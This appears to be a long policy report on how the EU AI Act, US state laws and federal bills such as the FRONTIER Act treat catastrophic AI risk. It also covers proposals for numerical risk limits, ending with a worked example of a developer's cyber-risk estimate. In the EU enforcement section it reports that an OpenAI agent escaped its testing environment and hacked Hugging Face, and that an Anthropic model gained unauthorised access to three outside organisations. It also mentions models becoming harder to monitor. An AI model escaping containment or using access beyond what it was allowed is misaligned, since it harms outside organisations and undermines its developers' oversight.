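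A company could satisfy much of the code without moving far from that practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the code's third draft. In the template, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for chemical and biological weapons if its guidance "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts attempting an attack that could kill more than 100 people. The template doesn't quantify that increase. Three of its six cyberattack scenarios involve damage of $10 billion or more, also with no estimate of how often such attacks might happen.

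METR does not present the template as an ideal framework, and companies can adapt the wording. METR also warns in it that scores on the listed tests do not clearly map to a model's capacity for real-world harm. This is a serious gap because a company that reports only a test score has skipped the part of the analysis that Measure 3.4 covers. A later version, METR (2025), follows the final code and adds a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

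Outsiders may not find out how much companies have changed. The AI Office is entitled to unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but a company could give the AI Office a percentage and tell the public only that the risk is low.

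### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

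The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

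Accidents over the summer provided the first serious test of the EU's rules. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

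In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions could expose a weak risk assessment, but they are mainly about what happened and what the companies did next. By Uuk's account, the Commission did not ask for a probability in any of them.

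By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. The Act's text supports both sides. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

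Signatories to the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but before release they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose, unless the results warrant more. They normally have until the model goes on the market to complete the full assessment, which includes an estimate of probability and severity. A model that escapes from a laboratory during testing could therefore cause damage before the company has to produce an estimate.

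## What do American laws and bills ask developers to estimate?

No American law requires an AI developer to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Under them, a large developer must publish its method for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also have outside organisations judge whether the benefits of a developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't require a numerical estimate, but that comparison is hard to make without one.

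| Law or bill | Which harms count | Must anyone estimate likelihood? | Who receives the assessment | Is any level of risk forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | One incident with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | The public; the state's emergency office for internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Similar to California | No | The public and the state | No |
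| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Similar to California | No | The public and the state; auditors check compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | Similar, plus help with cyber weapons | Verifiers must consider it, but need not give a number | The Commerce Department; the public sees a redacted version | Only "imminent" catastrophic risk, if the government issues an order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not enacted) | Incidents such as loss of control or use as a weapon | The government would collect data on it | The Energy Department | No, but developers could not release a model without taking part in testing |

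### The three state laws

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A risk is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and could lead to a single incident on the scale shown in the table. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
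- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious harms. The developer in the previous section worries that criminals could use its model to black out a power grid. If the criminals direct the attack themselves, it does not count under SB 53, however likely or expensive it is. A hundred separate incidents that each kill 40 people would not count either.

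The word "material" is the definition's only reference to probability, and the law does not specify whether a one-in-1,000 chance is material. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Because these are capability thresholds, a developer can comply by comparing test scores with limits it chose itself.

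The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This second duty can apply to a model long before its release, when signatories to the EU code may still be relying on lighter tests.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The state later rewrote the law to resemble California's. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm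 KPMG.

Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, keeps the audits but otherwise closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they are following their own frameworks. An auditor might discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but would find nothing wrong if the company had kept to a framework that promised very little.

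### The argument over disclosure

Under these laws, a developer can discover a serious risk, describe it honestly and release the model anyway. Suppose a developer concludes that its model has a 5 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that kills more than 50 people. In California, it could face a fine of up to $1 million for misleading the public about that risk, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the release if the developer's own framework allows it.

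The laws may also reward vague commitments. A company breaks the law if it commits to withholding any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and then ignores that commitment, but it can hardly ever be shown to have broken a commitment to "carefully consider" the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a serious federal system must confirm both that developers meet standards and that the standards are effective. An audit against a company's own framework only partly confirms that the company meets standards, and does not confirm that those standards are effective.

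The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. Legislators who set a limit today would be guessing, but a few years of published frameworks and incident reports could show them which precautions work. American nuclear regulation developed in a partly similar order, since the NRC made wider use of risk estimates only after most plant owners had voluntarily produced a PRA. Unlike frontier AI developers, though, those plants already had to meet hundreds of deterministic requirements.

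Disclosure requirements are also easier to enact. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, a disclosure bill by the same senator, became law a year later. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

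Test scores from ten companies would show legislators how quickly capabilities are improving, but not how often to expect harm or whether one company's safeguards reduce it more than another's. SB 53 does not set a common format for risk assessments, so even comparing two companies' assessments could be difficult.

### Who would assess risk under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. It uses California's 10²⁶ threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, but also counts help with cyber weapons that is not publicly available. The criminals' attack on the power grid could therefore count even if they directed it themselves. The damage would still have to exceed $1 billion, and the bill counts only damage to or loss of property, so the cost of a week's lost business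 might not qualify.

The bill has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor; report on internal risks |
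| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it.

The bill would require a large developer's framework to identify "risk thresholds". It describes them as a way to tell whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", so they too are capability thresholds, despite the name.

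The bill's "independent verification organisations" would have a much broader task than the auditors in Illinois. A verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, and whether the developer follows them. It would have access to unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so. Its work would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

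The Under Secretary would license verifiers after reviewing their proposed metrics and methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this approach because methods can change without a new law. Fathom, which supports independent verification, likes that it combines one public standard with competing verifiers. It is uncertain whether any organisation could do this work well, and the standard is harder to apply than it looks.

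### The risk-benefit test

A verifier would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the definition the benchmark for verifiers' assessments.

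To say that one thing outweighs another, the verifier has to put them on a common scale. The simplest way is to compare expected values. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it might cause is an engineered pandemic that kills 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the harm is $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if:

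probability × $1 trillion < $20 billion

probability < 0.02 per year

A verifier that approves this model implies that the chance of such a pandemic is below 2 per cent a year, even if its report never mentions a probability. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people instead, the chance would have to be below 0.02 per cent a year, or one in 5,000. The verifier could call both chances "low", so that word would not show whether the model passes.

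The bill still does not require a number, and words would sometimes be enough. If everyone agrees that a model has large benefits and is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, nobody needs to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risk. American juries make similar judgements in negligence cases. They weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it, and seldom put a figure on the probability. A number becomes important in close cases, where the verifier's decision also matters most.

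The bill instructs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, so the Under Secretary could require a probability range and the assumptions behind it without a new law. The Under Secretary could also require only a written explanation.

The test has several weaknesses, whether or not the verifier uses numbers:

- **It is lenient towards smaller catastrophes.** On a simple expected-value calculation, the model above would pass even if it caused a $1 billion disaster every year, because its benefits are 20 times as large. The bill tells verifiers to consider probability and magnitude, not to multiply them, so a verifier could give extra weight to disasters. But it would have to decide how much.
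- **It does not require cheap improvements.** Suppose the chance of the smaller pandemic is 1 per cent a year, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model passes. If a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, it would prevent $9 billion of expected harm, but the developer would not need it to pass. A British nuclear operator would have to adopt a measure like that.
- **It counts more benefits than harms.** The verifier weighs all of a model's anticipated benefits against catastrophic risk alone. Ordinary fraud, for example, would not count against the model.
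- **It has no baseline for benefits.** If people could get $19 billion of the $20 billion from models already on the market, the new model adds only $1 billion. The chance of the smaller pandemic would then have to be below 0.1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. The bill does not say which figure to use.

Uncertainty makes the comparison even harder. If the verifier thinks the chance of the smaller pandemic is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the expected loss is between $5 billion and $50 billion, so the model passes at the low end of the range and fails at the high end. The NRC faced the same problem with core damage and chose to compare the mean with its guidelines. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers decide which value to compare unless the Under Secretary decides for them.

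The FRONTIER test also raises a question of fairness, because it allows a more useful model to impose more risk, and many of the people who bear that risk may never use the model. The NRC's health objectives, by contrast, limit the risk to people near a reactor regardless of how valuable its electricity is.

### What happens if a developer fails

If a verifier finds safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrective actions. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer sends this opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the original assessment.

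The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire a verifier, deny it access or mislead the government about the results, but not for developers that fail the risk-benefit test. On the bill's wording alone, a developer that fails the test could respond on time that it disagrees with the verifier and pay nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but the bill does not specify a penalty for breaking them.

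The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

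The bill does not make clear how high the risk would have to be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk must be present or impending but the harm need not be, so a model could qualify because a material risk exists today, even if any harm is probably years away. A court might instead require that the harm itself be close. The model's benefits don't count under either reading, so the Secretary could suspend a model that had passed the verifier's test.

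If the Secretary of Commerce has published relevant methods, the bill requires a technical assessment that applies them before a final order, but it does not require the Secretary to publish any. Unless Commerce officials set out their methods beforehand, they would have as little guidance as the NRC staff had at Davis-Besse.

### The bill's prospects and the fate of the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of what the states have done by barring them from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

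Overriding state laws was the most disputed part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two sponsors released in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, welcomed the change but asked for improvements in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill's list of areas where it overrides state law does not mention limits on risk, so a state could argue that it may still ban the release of models above a certain risk level, as New York once planned to.

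In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the House Energy and Commerce Committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He wanted to add rules on containing models after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still waiting in the committee in September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then take over the majority, as Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The bill's sponsors come from both parties and could reintroduce it, but they would have to start the process over.

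### Other federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the government responsible for estimating risk. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a developer losing control of a model or an adversary turning one into a weapon. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill mentions likelihood more directly than the state laws do, but it sets no limit on it. A developer that took part could release its model whatever the test results, unless Congress later added a stricter rule. Congress has not enacted the bill.

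Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. To decide when training is too risky, officials could, for example, set a numerical limit or list forbidden capabilities. A list would be easier to check but would give less information about the likely harm.

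The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how companies organise and check their safety work, but do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

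A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making one and to check that it matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that told its auditor a risk was negligible but called it material in a filing to California would have to explain the difference.

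## Who has proposed that AI developers submit numbers, and what would they submit?

Several researchers want AI developers to give numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, but they disagree about the purpose. No law in the EU or the United States requires such estimates. Max Tegmark hopes they would win support for regulation, while Stuart Russell wants companies to prove that the risk is below a fixed limit before they release a model. Other researchers would use the estimates mainly to determine which capabilities are too dangerous.

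### Numbers for public debate

Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly put the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere at less than one in three million. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*, a Guardian article from May 2025, he said that companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about the risk was not enough.

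Tegmark asks companies to calculate a figure but sets no limit on it, so a company that calculated 30 per cent could still go ahead unless governments acted. He expects that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules.

Some chief executives already give numbers in interviews. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, and Sundar Pichai of Google put it at 10 per cent. Neither figure refers to a particular model or period, so nobody can compare it with a yearly limit or identify which assumption to dispute. The companies would have to settle these details before their Compton constants measured the same thing.

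### Numbers for setting capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can use it directly, by estimating the risk of a planned release and adding safeguards if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, to work out which capabilities would make the risk unacceptable, and then test its models for those capabilities. Most industries use risk thresholds directly. The NRC's safety goals are an exception, because the agency uses them mainly to judge its rules rather than individual plants.

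Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend relying mainly on the indirect method for now. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the modelled risk exceeds the acceptable level. Its everyday decisions would then depend mostly on capability tests, which are much less uncertain than risk estimates. The company could also consider a risk estimate directly when deciding on a release, but only as one factor among several. In nuclear power, this approach would be called risk-informed rather than risk-based. The recommendation could change if risk estimates became more reliable.

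They still want risk thresholds because, without them, a company setting capability thresholds may restrict a harmless ability or tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another. A company that expressed its cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, could check that it was treating them consistently. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

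Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. Each developer would state a risk tolerance, preferably as a maximum probability per year of a given amount of harm. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer could describe it in words and put a number only on the probability. One of their examples is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

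The developer then translates its tolerance into two kinds of measurement: key risk indicators, which track the danger (such as a model's score on hacking tasks), and key control indicators, which track the safeguards (such as the number of times a month that users get around them). In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million of damage below 1 per cent a year. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that links like this one are still difficult to establish.

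Campos and colleagues propose a stricter procedure than the one Koessler and colleagues recommend. If the safeguards fall short of the required level, the developer has to stop development until they meet it. Both groups think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk. Until regulators do, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

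### Numbers that decide whether a company can release a model

Touzet and colleagues, including Campos, outline a system in which regulators compare a developer's audited risk estimates with a limit before certifying a model for release. They present this as one option and leave policymakers to set the limit and to decide matters such as who sets the modelling standards and whether the results should be public.

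Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety. One of their precedents is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. It certifies submarines on evidence from tests, measurements and observations, and does not accept probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot yet provide comparable proof for today's AI models, and call for research into provably safe models. Even then, a probability of zero is probably too much to ask, because a proof covers only the conditions it assumes.

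In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked companies for proof that they can reduce the risk of losing control to one in 100 million per year, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session, reports that he suggested the same figure for human extinction. These are different limits. If one loss of control in ten led to extinction, limiting the risk of losing control to one in 100 million would limit the risk of extinction to one in a billion.

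In the 2025 interview, Russell put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million and derived from it an extinction limit of between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. His meltdown figure is much stricter than the NRC's core damage benchmark of one in 10,000, but it matches the lower British objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

The limit is easier to defend in terms of expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year equals an average of 80 deaths a year, not counting the loss of future generations. Russell also concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The lower figure implies a present risk of one in 1,000 per year, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century.

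In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He listed behaviours that developers should prove their systems will not exhibit, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers, but he did not give a numerical limit. According to Stellar Moments, he now thinks the acceptable frequency of a behaviour should depend on the harm it does, so an AI system impersonating a human might be tolerable once a month.

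A regulator could use a limit without banning every model that exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could require a company to notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have a veto, or to run more thorough tests. The regulator could also set two limits, as in British nuclear regulation.

### A failure rate measured by testing

All the estimates so far depend on guesses about how people will use or misuse a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a number that comes from testing the AI system itself. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would have to show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that the system's failure rate is below that limit.

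The main example is an automatic brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The developer starts with photographs that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The developer averages these estimates over many photographs, adds a margin for sampling error and compares the result with the limit.

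Suppose the wrong answer gets an average confidence of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the brake fails if the confidence exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve puts the chance of exceeding it at about one in a billion. But a few thousand altered copies show only that the bell curve fits near the average, and the estimate depends on how well it fits six standard deviations away.

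The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl use a limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation, borrowed from aviation, and calculate the margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin *t* and 99 per cent confidence, the number of photographs needed is:

n = ln(100) ÷ 2t²

A margin of one in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million photographs, and a margin of one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸, which no developer could collect. Levy and Perl note that the formula is very conservative, and their braking example illustrates the procedure but does not certify a real car. With these sample sizes, the method could support a limit of perhaps one failure in several hundred altered images, but not a limit close to the aviation standard.

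The method suits image classifiers and other systems with a narrow task and well-defined inputs. It works poorly for language models because their confidence scores often do not follow a bell curve when the tester introduces typing errors. In one such test, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and say that how to govern general-purpose models remains an open problem. A frontier developer therefore could not use their certificate to show that criminals are unlikely to cause a disaster with its model.

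### An invented submission

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to estimate how its new model would affect the risk of a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion. The developer expects criminals to make 20 serious attempts a year. It estimates that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding without the model and a 0.4 per cent chance with it.

Baseline risk: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 attacks per year

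Total risk with the model: 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 attacks per year

Added risk: 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 attacks per year

The model would therefore raise the average from one successful attack every 50 years to one every 12 or 13 years. With the model, the chance of at least one attack in a given year is 7.7 per cent, slightly lower than the expected number of attacks per year, because a few years would have more than one.

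The developer is unsure of all three inputs, so it also gives a low and a high value for each. It then plans a safeguard, such as checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious requests, and expects this to remove 90 per cent of the added risk.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
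| Increase due to the model (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Baseline attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Added attacks per year, no safeguard | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Added attacks per year, with safeguard | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| Total attacks per year, with safeguard | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.116 |

Suppose the regulator allows a model to add no more than 0.01 attacks per year. The best estimate without the safeguard is six times that limit. The safeguard reduces it to 0.006, which is within the limit, although the high estimate still exceeds it. If the limit were 0.001, the best estimate would be six times the limit even with the safeguard.

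The result depends heavily on the 90 per cent. If the safeguard removed only 80 per cent of the added risk, the model would add 0.012 attacks per year and fail even the more lenient limit. To pass that limit, the safeguard has to remove at least 83 per cent of the added risk:

1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 0.83

Campos and colleagues want developers to work out this kind of relationship. Once the limit and the model's abilities are fixed, the developer can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. For the stricter limit, the required strength is about 98 per cent.

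The developer could also use the lenient limit to set a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. With 20 attempts a year and no safeguard, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.05 percentage points, without exceeding the limit. The developer would then look for a test score that corresponds to that increase, and could test each new model against the score without repeating the whole calculation.

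The developer also assumes, though the table does not show it, that the number of attempts is the same with and without the model. More people may attempt an attack if the model makes it easier. If the model raised the number of attempts from 20 to 50, the total without the safeguard would be 50 × 0.004 = 0.2 attacks per year, and the added risk would be 0.18 instead of 0.06. A good reporting form would have fields for the number of attempts in both cases.

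### Total or added risk

In the example, a single developer could not meet a limit of 0.01 on total risk even by cancelling its model, because the baseline is already 0.02. Koessler and colleagues therefore generally prefer limits on added risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so added risk and total risk are the same.

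They also want developers to report the absolute increase rather than the percentage change. The model in the example quadruples the chance of success, which sounds alarming, but a rise from one in a billion to four in a billion is also a quadrupling. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

The regulator must also define the baseline. It could be a world without AI, a world with the models already on the market, or a world with competitors' models but none of the developer's own. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the chance of success by 0.03 percentage points over the last. Each model adds 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006 attacks per year compared with its predecessor, so it stays under the lenient limit. Together they add 0.06, which is six times the limit. A developer could justify even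 more risk if its baseline also included the models it expected from competitors. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The marginal-risk clauses in some companies' safety frameworks create the same problem.

A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a chosen year, would prevent this, but it would become harder to estimate over time because analysts would have to imagine how attackers and defenders would have developed without the newer models.

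Defenders can use the model too. If it helped them stop a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total without the safeguard would fall from 0.08 to 0.06 and the added risk from 0.06 to 0.04. A regulator could allow this deduction because the purpose is to reduce actual attacks. It should still ask for separate figures, since defenders may take years to adopt a tool that criminals start using immediately.

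### Models, companies and years

A limit for each model is simple to apply at release, but a company could multiply its allowance by releasing more models. A limit for the whole company avoids that and also covers models the company uses only internally. But adding up the estimates for each model can overstate the risk. If criminals could use any of five similar models for the same 20 attempts, the five together would add little more risk than one alone, so the company would need a single estimate for all its models.

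The period over which risk is measured also matters. Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A limit per hour of use would let a popular AI model cause more total harm than an obscure one, so a yearly limit better matches the public's concern. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. An estimate that covered only harm in the first year would miss most of that risk.

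If anyone can download a model, the developer cannot end the risk by withdrawing it. If the invented model added 0.006 attacks per year for ten years, it would add 0.06 attacks in total. A regulator could ask for two figures for such a model, one for the next year and one for as long as people are likely to keep using it.

The rule also has to specify where the harm occurs and what counts as causing it. A state regulator might care only about attacks on its own residents, but a developer that sells its model worldwide could not realistically make a separate estimate for each state. Koessler and colleagues think the geographical scope may have to be unlimited. They also suggest at least asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, and perhaps excluding indirect effects such as harm to workers who lose their jobs.

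### How much harm, and how sure

The invented submission treats a $1.1 billion attack and a $100 billion attack as the same event. Multiplying probability by cost would still hide the rare disasters, so the regulator could set limits at several levels of severity, as many do in other industries. For example, with the safeguard in place, the developer might report:

| Damage | Added attacks per year | Limit |
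|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Over $10 billion | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Over $100 billion | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

This model passes at the first two levels but fails at the third, which the regulator would not have discovered from the first line alone.

The size of a limit also has to depend on which accidents it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI regulator allowed 0.01 attacks per year for each type of target, a developer could add 0.03 per year by counting attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals separately.

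Other industries offer little help in choosing the numbers. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Few regulators seem to have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. International maritime regulators did, using company revenue as a measure of benefit. That would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

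The regulator must then decide whether to compare the limit with the median, the mean or a higher percentile of the estimate. Suppose the low and high inputs in the example are the ends of 90 per cent ranges, and the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, as core damage frequency did in the earlier example. With the safeguard, the median added risk is 0.006 attacks per year, the mean is about 0.008 and the 95th percentile is about 0.022. The model therefore meets the limit of 0.01 if the regulator uses the median or the mean, but not if it uses the 95th percentile. The NRC uses the mean for changes to a reactor's licence, but it also has failure records for most of the equipment. An AI regulator might prefer a higher percentile, which would reward developers for reducing uncertainty as well as risk but would also keep some safe models off the market.

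### Dividing a limit among developers

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They compare it to a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities, so a company focused on coding might use more of its budget on cyber risks. Levy and Perl similarly divide their limit for the brake among glare, scratches and noise, according to how often each occurs, but a limit is harder to divide among competing companies.

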